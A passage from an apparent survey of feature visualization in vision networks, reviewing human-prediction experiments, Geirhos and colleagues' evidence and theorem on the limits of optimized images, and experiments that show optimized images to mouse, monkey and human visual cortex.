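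In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested this using images in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials and other concepts. For each unit, they marked the regions where it was most active and compared them with the outlines of each concept. The score is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. If a unit's regions cover 100 pixels, a concept's outlines cover 300, and they share 80, the score is 80/320, or 0.25. They counted a unit as a detector if its score for some concept exceeded 0.04.

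They then rotated the 256 channels in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on photographs of places. A rotation replaces the channels with an equal number of mixtures that together carry the same information. For example, a wheel unit with activation $w$ and a dog unit with activation $d$ become $(w+d)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(w-d)/\sqrt{2}$. A classifier could recover $w$ and $d$ exactly, but each mixture depends on both wheels and dogs. After a random rotation, the number of distinct concepts that had a detector fell by 80%.

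This is strong evidence that single units are special. But the threshold of 0.04 is low, and Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that the method can recognize only concepts in its labeled collection. It therefore misses directions that respond to something coherent but unlabeled.

Szegedy and colleagues' observation can still be correct. A trained layer tends to give similar activations to similar images, so the images that most strongly activate almost any direction will have something in common. A person who looks for a shared theme will often find one, even if the direction matches a labeled concept poorly. Olah and colleagues wrote that, in their experience, random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than single units do. They had almost no idea how to choose meaningful directions, or whether particularly meaningful ones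 exist.

Later work has offered an explanation for mixed units and a way to look for directions that each represent one feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes how a network can represent more features than it has units, but with interference when the features occur together. Suppose a layer has two units and represents cats as (1, 0), foxes as (0, 1) and cars as (0.7, 0.7). Each unit then responds to cars as well as to one animal, although the layer has a separate direction for each of the three.

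Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested learned directions in three experiments with 481 people. For each of 80 units in a 50-layer ResNet, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and approximated the layer's activations $A$ as $ZD^{\mathsf T}$, where $Z$ and $D$ have no negative entries. The columns of $D$ are ten directions, and $Z$ gives the strength of each direction in each photograph. They kept the direction that was strongest in the most photographs. In one experiment, they did the same for VGG16.

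Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a unit or a direction and chose which of two new photographs shared the same pattern. They consistently did better with the learned directions, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. The experiments used only photographs, so they do not compare photographs with optimized images. But they suggest that some pictures of units are confusing because the unit itself has no single subject, which a better optimization method would not fix.

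### Predicting which photograph activates a channel

Borowski and colleagues were the first to test whether optimized images help people predict the responses of a network's hidden layers. They used GoogLeNet, the network for which Olah and colleagues had developed their 2017 method. In the main version of the task, participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it least. These were either optimized images made with the 2017 method or photographs from ImageNet. Participants also saw two new photographs, one with a very high activation and one with a very low activation, and had to pick the first, which they would do 50% of the time by guessing.

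The first experiment had 10 participants and the second had 23. The ranges below are two standard errors either way:

| Experiment and references | Optimized images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First, nine strongest and nine weakest | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Second, nine strongest and nine weakest | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| Second, one strongest only | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

Participants in the first experiment scored close to chance without reference images, so the optimized images helped. Photographs helped more, which surprised Borowski and colleagues, who had included them as a simple baseline. When participants answered correctly, they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A few people described the optimized images as exhausting to understand.

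People with experience of convolutional networks did no better than others, so the optimized images were not simply too technical for beginners. Choosing channels that seemed especially interpretable, mostly ones that Olah and colleagues had singled out, made no significant difference either, and photographs still helped people more than the optimized images did.

The result is convincing for this task, but the task favors photographs. The references and the correct answer came from the same group of strongly activating photographs, so they tend to share both the features that cause the activation and those that only correlate with it. In the dog's-eye example, the nine references and the correct answer would all show dogs' faces, so a participant who wrongly believed that the channel detects faces would still answer correctly. Borowski and colleagues replied that explanations are mainly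 supposed to show how units behave on natural inputs. That is a fair defense of the test as a measure of prediction, but the test doesn't show whether optimization is better at identifying causes.

People can also succeed by ruling out what a unit does not respond to. Colin and colleagues (2026) repeated a version of the task from later work on other networks, but replaced the nine most strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which give little information about the unit, and kept the weakest ones. Participants still scored 60.0% for a 50-layer ResNet and 53.6% for a vision transformer, both significantly above chance. Some of the accuracy in such experiments therefore comes from elimination. This cannot explain the whole advantage of photographs, because they also outperformed optimized images when Borowski and colleagues showed only strongly activating references.

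### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

In response to comments from reviewers and audiences, the same group designed a test of causal understanding, which they reported in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90-pixel square covering a different part. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

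This is a better test of the argument for optimization. Both copies show the same dog, so a participant who knows only that the channel has something to do with dogs still has to work out which part of the dog matters.

Five groups of 50 online participants each saw a different kind of reference:

| References | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60 ± 3% |
| Nine optimized images | 67 ± 4% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both kinds, or photographs blurred except for one important patch | 66% to 67% |

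Participants did significantly better with every kind of reference than with none, but no kind was significantly better than another. Two of the researchers, who knew the task thoroughly, scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores.

People did slightly better with references than without them, but only about four points better than simple rules that ignore the channel. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible was right 63% of the time, and so was always choosing the copy whose square covered the less varied area.

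The experiment does not support the claim that optimized images are better at revealing causes. It does not show that photographs are better in general either, since their large advantage in the earlier task disappeared. The online setting did not cause this change, because photographs again worked better when the researchers repeated the earlier task's main comparison online. A likely explanation is that photographs help mainly when a person can match the overall subject, which the covered copies make impossible.

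The test may have been too insensitive to detect a modest difference between the references. The partly blurred photographs singled out an important patch, yet they helped no more than ordinary photographs. A large square can cover several features at once, and the two copies sometimes had similar activations. Accuracy tended to be higher when the activations differed more, and it varied greatly between channels, from near chance for many to high for a few.

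### More networks and harder choices

Both experiments used one network from 2014. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the first task, with nine strong and nine weak references, on nine networks. These included GoogLeNet, larger convolutional networks, vision transformers, networks trained on 400 million images, and an adversarially trained ResNet. More than 1,900 people took part. After quality checks, at least 63 participants remained for each network, and each unit had responses from 30 people.

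Participants scored roughly 80% with photographs for every network. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made units easier to understand, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. Optimized images were less helpful than photographs in every comparison. They were much more helpful for the adversarially trained ResNet than for the ordinary one, though still far less helpful than photographs. This fits the earlier work of Engstrom and colleagues, who had obtained more readable pictures from robust networks.

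This makes it unlikely that the original result was specific to GoogLeNet. But the comparison is less fair for newer networks, because researchers had developed the optimization method mainly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each unit, but kept most of the other settings. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores with optimized images, but not with photographs. Part of the gap may therefore arise because the 2017 method works less well on newer networks, a problem Fel and colleagues also found.

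Zimmermann and colleagues also ran a harder version of the experiment on two ResNets. Earlier trials had used the photographs with the very highest and lowest activations. When the stronger photograph came from around the 99th percentile instead, scores with optimized images fell close to chance, and scores with photographs also fell sharply. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than almost all others do, so people had learned little about the unit's ordinary behavior from either kind of reference image. The distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, which gave no sign that the harder photographs activated the units for a different reason.

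The experiments did not test one advantage of photographs, which is that they can show a unit's whole range of activations. *Feature Visualization* had named this as one of the main benefits of using them. Even in the harder trials, all the references came from the ends of the range, so the experiments compared two ways of showing a unit's extremes. An investigator who browses the whole collection, including photographs with moderate activations, might do better.

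People understood some units well from one kind of reference image, photographs or optimized images, and poorly from the other. Scores for the two kinds were moderately correlated in a few networks, but there was no general trend. These differences are a reason to look at both kinds, although in the 2021 experiment a mixture of five photographs and four optimized images was no better than either kind alone.

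Such tests are too expensive to run on every unit. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Some of these researchers later replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar each new image looks to the references. According to Colin and colleagues (2024), the program's scores correlate strongly with the human results. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) likewise checks a computed measure against people's choices, on the grounds that nobody can state exact conditions for most everyday categories.

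### Tests with newer methods

Fel and colleagues defend optimized images, suggesting that they may have done poorly because they looked unrealistic and because people saw them without other explanations. Their method, MACO, helped people in the occlusion task, but no group saw photographs. Their 2017-style images gave no significant benefit, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues had found a small one in 2021. The 2021 experiment used hidden channels in GoogLeNet, while Fel and colleagues used the class outputs of three other networks.

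*Feature Accentuation* (2024) does include photographs. Its method starts the search from a particular photograph $x_0$ and maximizes

$$a(\tau(x)) - \lambda\,\big\|f_\ell(\tau(x)) - f_\ell(\tau(x_0))\big\|$$

where $\tau$ is a random transformation and $f_\ell$ gives the activations of a chosen layer. The second term keeps the network's response to the new image close to its response to the photograph, and $\lambda$ sets how strictly it does so. The result should exaggerate whatever activated the unit in that photograph. For unrelated targets it can be misleading. Accentuating "school bus" in a picture of an iguana adds features of a bus, although the network found none there. The method therefore fades out regions that contributed little to the activation.

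The experiment concerned photographs that activate a unit strongly but differ from its top photographs, so the top photographs might be poor guides. Participants had to choose which of two similar photographs also activated the unit:

| Explanation | Accuracy ± one standard error |
|---|---|
| None | 50.3 ± 5.1% |
| Top photographs | 55.9 ± 5.0% |
| Accentuated photograph | 58.4 ± 5.0% |

Unusual photographs are a sensible place to look for an advantage, because a unit may respond to one for reasons that its strongest examples do not show. The optimized image's lead over top photographs is 2.5 percentage points, half of either standard error. The paper reports a $p$-value of 0.021 for the method's advantage, which is hard to reconcile with standard errors that large. Part of any advantage could also come from starting the optimized image from the photograph in question, since the top photographs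 came from elsewhere.

Colin and colleagues (2026) replaced the choice between two photographs with tasks that participants could not solve by elimination. Participants saw a MACO picture of a feature, nine strongly activating photographs, and maps showing where the feature was active in those photographs. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph, and in another, they described the feature in words. The clicking task could distinguish an eye from a face, so it would suit a comparison of optimized images with photographs. The study did not make that comparison, because every participant saw both kinds of image.

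Its 377 participants were also sometimes confident but wrong. Among six vision transformers, they were most confident about the features of DINOv2, rating their confidence at 3.68 out of 5 on average. Yet DINOv2 scored lowest in the clicking task, at 71, where chance is 50 and the best network scored 86. Ratings of how clear a picture seems, which several newer methods rely on, are therefore a poor substitute for testing whether people can predict what the unit does.

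## Whether the image reflects the network or the method

An optimized image can help people predict a unit's responses even when some of its content comes from the search. Nguyen and colleagues note at the end of their 2019 survey that, with a powerful image prior, it is unclear whether a feature in the picture comes from the prior, the network or both. Comparing networks is harder still, because a prior may suit one network or dataset better than another, and networks of different depths often need different search settings. Two pictures can therefore differ even if the units respond to the same thing.

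In the tests with blurred, cut-up and miscolored photographs, their own generator did better on this point than they had expected. They suggest that optimized images could therefore be used to find programming errors, such as one that reorders the color channels of every image before it reaches the network. Accuracy scores might not reveal this error, because the network also learns from the miscolored images, but its optimized images would have the wrong colors. However, a generator can still add an object's usual surroundings by itself.

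Without a learned prior, the search is less constrained and can produce images unlike those the network normally receives. Such images may show something true about the network that has little to do with how it handles photographs, so removing the prior doesn't settle whether an image reflects the network or the method.

### Optimized images and photographs inside GoogLeNet

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether optimized images and photographs of the same class produce similar activations across a network's layers. If a picture made for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate many of the units that photographs of cats activate, such as units for paws. They used GoogLeNet and the 2017 method, and visualized class outputs because the intended subject of each output is known.

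They picked ten classes at random and made ten optimized images for each. They then compared these with photographs that the network had classified correctly. For each layer, they computed the Spearman correlation between the activations that two images produce. It is 1 if both images rank the layer's units in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. GoogLeNet's largest layer has 802,816 units, and they estimated that comparing all the validation photographs in every layer would take about 1,800 years, so they used a sample. Finally, they put the result on a common scale:

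$$\text{score} = \frac{s_{\text{opt}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{opt}}$ is the average correlation between optimized images and photographs of the same class, $s_{\text{same}}$ the average between two photographs of the same class, and $s_{\text{diff}}$ the average between photographs of different classes. If these were 0.22, 0.30 and 0.20, the score would be 0.2.

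The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, the activations for an optimized image of a cat were about as similar to those for photographs of cats as the activations for a photograph of an airplane or a pizza would be. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with baselines from two other collections of photographs to test whether any unfamiliar image would score low. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for standard networks, and NINCO contains only objects from outside those classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class were more similar to one another than optimized images were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset is therefore not enough to explain the low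 scores.

Geirhos and colleagues tested only the class outputs of one network with one method, so their evidence is narrower than their conclusion that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. Pictures of hidden units, which often show a single texture or part, might do better or worse. The scale can also exaggerate small differences. Geirhos and colleagues left out layers in which the two baselines differed by less than 0.01, but in a layer where the baselines differ by 0.02, a change of 0.01 in the correlation moves the score by half the scale. Low scores in the early layers are not a serious fault, since a picture can show the right object with the wrong fine texture. The low scores in the middle of the network are more damaging, because units there are supposed to respond to the object parts that the pictures seem to show.

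A high score would not prove that a picture is a good explanation. Photographs that strongly activate a unit pass the test automatically, even if their backgrounds mislead people about what the unit detects. Geirhos and colleagues present the test as a necessary condition and recommend it to anyone who proposes a new method.

They also found that optimized images usually activate the units of an ordinary ResNet-50 far more strongly than photographs do. In an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the two ranges of activation were closer, and for some units a photograph produced a slightly higher activation than the optimized image. Pictures from robust networks are therefore also closer to the network's normal operation in this respect.

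Deliberate deception is a separate risk. Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with full access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations mislead while its behavior on photographs hardly changes.

### What a maximum reveals about a function

The same work includes a theoretical result that doesn't depend on any particular network. It treats a unit as a function $f$ from images, with pixel values between 0 and 1, to activations between 0 and 1. In this idealized setting, the search works perfectly and returns the images with the lowest and highest activations, along with those two activations. A person then uses this information to predict $f(x)$ for other images, by any rule they like.

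A rule that always guesses halfway between the two activations is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee anything better. For every unit $f$ and every rule, there is a unit $f'$ of the same general kind, with exactly the same visualization, for which the prediction $\hat f$ satisfies

$$\max_x \left| f'(x) - \hat f(x) \right| \ge \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

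Two units that each receive a single pixel show why:

| Pixel value | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of unit A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Activation of unit B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For both units, a search can return a black pixel as the minimum and a white pixel as the maximum. But at a pixel value of 0.5, A's activation is 0 and B's is 1, so any single guess at the activation is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The visualization doesn't even show whether the activation at that value is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

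The theorem holds for unrestricted functions, neural networks, functions made of linear pieces, and functions that only rise or only fall. It also holds for networks that minimize the average error on some dataset. For convex functions, whose graphs curve only upward, the guaranteed error falls from half the range to a quarter. Knowing a limit on how fast the activation can change helps only if the limit is strict enough. Exact prediction is guaranteed only for constant functions and linear functions of a single input.

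The result for linear functions of several pixels differs from that of Erhan and colleagues, whose method recovers a linear unit's filter exactly, because the two constrain the image differently. Take the weights (2, −1, 2) from the earlier example. If each pixel may take any value from 0 to 1, the best image is (1, 0, 1), with an activation of 4, and the worst is (0, 1, 0), with an activation of −1. The weights (3, −1, 1) give the same two images and activations, yet the units respond differently to (1, 0, 0), with activations of 2 and 3. If the image's norm is fixed instead, each unit's best image is a scaled copy of its own weights, so the two units produce different images. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularization could make linear functions predictable in this way. A restriction on the search can therefore make a picture more informative about the network, although people usually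 suspect restrictions when a picture misleads.

How much the theorem matters in practice depends on how often trained networks contain misleading units like $f'$. Geirhos and colleagues say their result concerns the worst case and leave this question open, though they point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. But the theorem's definition of a trained network allows any data, while a real investigator knows that the network learned from photographs of things such as dogs and cars. That knowledge excludes many of the possibilities the theorem allows, though nobody can say how many.

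People predicted GoogLeNet's responses better than chance in Borowski and colleagues' experiments. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a person's way of reading the pictures can suit the units in an experiment. But the person can't know beforehand which units it suits. The theorem doesn't favor photographs either, since two units can share their most activating photographs and respond differently to the rest. It is an argument against relying on extreme examples of any kind.

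The theory suggests that units with simpler responses should be easier to understand from their pictures. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 GoogLeNet units with human scores. They began each search from a photograph and measured how sharply the gradient turned between the first steps. Units whose gradient turned less tended to have higher scores, with a correlation of −0.36 between angle and score. A measure of how straight the entire search path was showed no relation to the scores, and the researchers call the evidence very preliminary.

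### The strongest image and the clearest one

A high activation does not by itself make a picture trustworthy. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, found that keeping the strongest result from several searches does not reliably select the clearest picture. TRIBE v2 is a model that predicts human brain activity as measured by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. It takes its visual information from V-JEPA 2, a transformer trained on video, and predicts the fMRI signal at about 20,000 points on the cortex.

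Bladon and Bent used gradient ascent in Fourier coordinates and avoided learned priors. For each of seven brain regions, they maximized the model's predicted activity in that region minus the average elsewhere. They ran five searches per region from different random starts, with the same settings throughout.

For the fusiform face area, a region known to respond to faces, the searches produced eyes, noses and mouths in varying arrangements. The highest predicted activation among these images was 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a face, 0.039 for a line drawing and −0.020 for random noise. But the clearest face that Bladon and Bent obtained did not have the highest activation.

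They recommend choosing a representative picture by eye from several runs. This gives a more readable picture, but someone who expects a face will choose the one that looks most like a face. They replaced one of the five face-area images in their main display with their clearest face, which makes the display slightly weaker evidence. The rest of the display avoids this problem by showing every run with its activation.

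Color is a clearer example of the method's influence. The main searches used grayscale. When Bladon and Bent allowed color and changed nothing else, the activation rose only from 0.339 to 0.343, but the image gained a pink and teal tint and a layer of fine static. Two images can activate the target almost equally and look quite different, and here the difference came from how the search represented the image.

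However, the method did not simply return what the researchers expected. For a region that responds to scenes, all five runs produced parallel lines that did not look much like scenes, and Bladon and Bent declined to interpret them further. Nobody was scanned, so the results describe only the model. Each comparison with a natural or drawn face used a single image.

### Optimized images shown to living brains

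Neuroscientists have gone further by showing optimized images to the animals whose neurons they were studying. Because a computer can't read a gradient from a living neuron, they usually record the neuron's responses to photographs, train a network to predict them, and optimize an image to maximize the predicted response. If the prediction is high only because of a quirk of the network, there is no particular reason to expect the real neuron to respond to the image.

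Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, did this in the primary visual cortex of five awake mice. They recorded more than 2,000 neurons in each mouse while it viewed 5,000 photographs, and trained a small convolutional network on the recordings overnight. They then used regularized gradient ascent, starting from random pixels, to optimize an image for each of 150 neurons per mouse. On later days, they showed these images to the same neurons, matching brightness and contrast across images.

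The classical account says that such neurons prefer soft-edged gratings. The optimized images instead contained sharp corners, checkerboards and curved strokes. Anyone familiar with the artifacts of strides and pooling might have dismissed the checkerboards, but the neurons usually responded more strongly to their optimized images than to the alternatives:

| Alternative image | Neurons tested | Stronger response to the optimized image | Significantly so | Significantly stronger response to the alternative |
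|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear filter | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best grating | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, cropped to match | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, uncropped | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The photographs were the best of 5,000 new ones, and a larger collection might have contained some that produced stronger responses. The 150 neurons were also among those that responded most reliably and whose responses the network predicted reasonably well. Walker and colleagues also observed that the best photographic patches looked strikingly similar to the optimized images, so the odd-looking features do occur in natural scenes. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) uses the same approach to study which changes to an image leave a neuron's response high.

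Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo applied the approach to macaque monkeys, also in 2019. They used a single layer of a deep network to predict the responses of neurons in V4, an area in the middle of the visual system. According to MIT News, the neurons were on average about 40 percent more active for the optimized images than for natural ones, although the optimized images did not resemble natural objects.

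*Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) guided the search directly with recordings from neurons, without a model of them. The recordings came from the inferotemporal cortex of macaques, a later visual area that responds to complex objects. Each round presented 40 images from Dosovitskiy and Brox's generator. A genetic algorithm kept the codes of the ten images that produced the strongest responses and made 30 new codes by mixing and mutating the old ones. Sessions lasted one to three hours, with up to 250 rounds.

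In 45 of 46 experiments, on six monkeys, responses to the generated images changed significantly over the session. The average gain was between 25 and 84 spikes per second, depending on the monkey. The strongest responses to generated and natural reference images differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the response to the generated image was stronger in 24 of them. In one of the few experiments where natural images did better, the recording site responded slightly more strongly to pictures of a familiar animal-care worker in a protective mask and gown.

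The generator could have limited what these images showed, but it did not force them to look like recognizable objects. Some resembled faces or bodies, while others fitted no obvious category. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* (2021) explains that this generator can draw arbitrary shapes from codes it was not trained on. Ponce and colleagues also tried the procedure on CaffeNet units, where the results are easier to check. For first-layer units, the evolved images resembled the known best stimulus. Although the procedure used no gradient, most evolved images activated their units more than any of 1.4 million photographs did. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) then tested the search more systematically on convolutional networks, because the same experiments would be impractical with living neurons.

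Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, applied activation maximization to human fMRI. They predicted brain responses from about 78,000 features of Inception v3 and optimized images for five visual regions over 2,500 steps, using Fourier coordinates and random transformations. In each of two people, four of the five regions responded more to images optimized for them than to images optimized for the other regions. The difference was significant in three regions for one person and in one for the other. Images based on four people's data also produced significantly selective responses in three regions when four other people viewed them. The study compared these images only with images optimized for other regions, so it doesn't show that optimized images produce stronger responses than photographs in humans.

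These experiments are good evidence that activation maximization can find something real about a system, even when the picture looks strange. They show that the image excites the neuron itself and not only the model of it. This is hardly in doubt for an artificial unit, because anyone can run the finished image through the network and read off the activation. It is less clear whether the image reveals anything about the unit's response to photographs, and a strong response from a living neuron does not answer that question either.

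A different experiment by Ponce and colleagues comes closer. They used AlexNet's activations to find photographs that were similar, moderately similar and very dissimilar to a neuron's evolved image. The neurons responded most to the similar photographs, and the average response fell by roughly 6 to 21 spikes per second with each step down in similarity, depending on the monkey. The evolved image therefore helped predict responses to new photographs. The same experiment would be easy to run on artificial units, and it would address the objection that Geirhos and colleagues raise more directly than the activation itself does.

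Experiments on living neurons also show the limits of describing a neuron with a single image. In two monkeys, changing the position, size or rotation of images altered a neuron's ranking of them more for evolved images than for natural ones, so an evolved image can be a poor guide to how well a neuron tolerates such changes. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026) reports that most neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to images with little in common, such as a centipede, a truck and a bridge.

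### Treating the image as a hypothesis

The method's main users accept much of this criticism. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that feature visualization alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding. Geirhos and colleagues similarly advise using the pictures to explore a network rather than to confirm a claim about it, and always combining them with other methods. On this view, an optimized image suggests a hypothesis about the unit, which researchers have to test with an experiment that doesn't use the image.

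Nguyen and colleagues describe two cases in which this worked. They searched for images that would make a captioning network produce the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch", and obtained branches without birds. This suggested that the network relied on the branch. When they edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, the caption still mentioned a bird. In the other case, videos optimized for an activity-recognition network looked like series of unrelated frames, which suggested that the network ignored frame order. Shuffling the frames of real videos left its top answers much the same. In both cases the evidence comes from the altered photographs and videos, so it would hold even if the generator, rather than the network, had determined how the optimized images looked.

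The most thorough example concerns a family of units in GoogLeNet's layer 3b whose optimized images show curves, each unit at a different orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined them in *Curve Detectors*, and a companion article, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), sets out the whole case. Apart from the optimized images, it rests on these checks:

- Photographs that strongly activate a unit contain curves at the expected orientation. Those that activate it moderately tend to contain less perfect curves or curves at a slightly different angle.
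- Drawn curves, which the researchers varied in orientation and curvature, activate a unit only near its preferred orientation. Straight lines and sharp corners do not activate it strongly.
- As a photograph of a curve rotates, the activation of one unit falls and that of the unit for the next orientation rises.
- The weights from earlier layers combine simpler line and curve detectors in a way that would detect a curve.
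- Later units that receive input from the curve detectors respond to shapes that contain curves, such as circles and spirals.
- Artificial curve detectors, with weights that the researchers set by hand according to this explanation, respond much like the originals.

The drawn curves and the weights are particularly useful for testing whether the method created the picture, because the drawings were made without gradient ascent and the weights can be read without any image. If the search had invented the curves, there would be no reason to expect these checks to match its results. The researchers still allow that some rare and different stimulus might activate the units.

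Most units are harder to test this way. A curve has an orientation and a radius, which a program can vary one at a time, and layer 3b is close enough to the pixels for people to follow the weights. A unit that responds to dogs' heads, or to both cats and cars, can't be tested with such a simple set of drawings, and its weights connect it to hundreds of channels that would need explaining first. Investigators can still edit photographs, cover parts of them and look at moderate activations, but these checks narrow down the explanation much less than those for curves.
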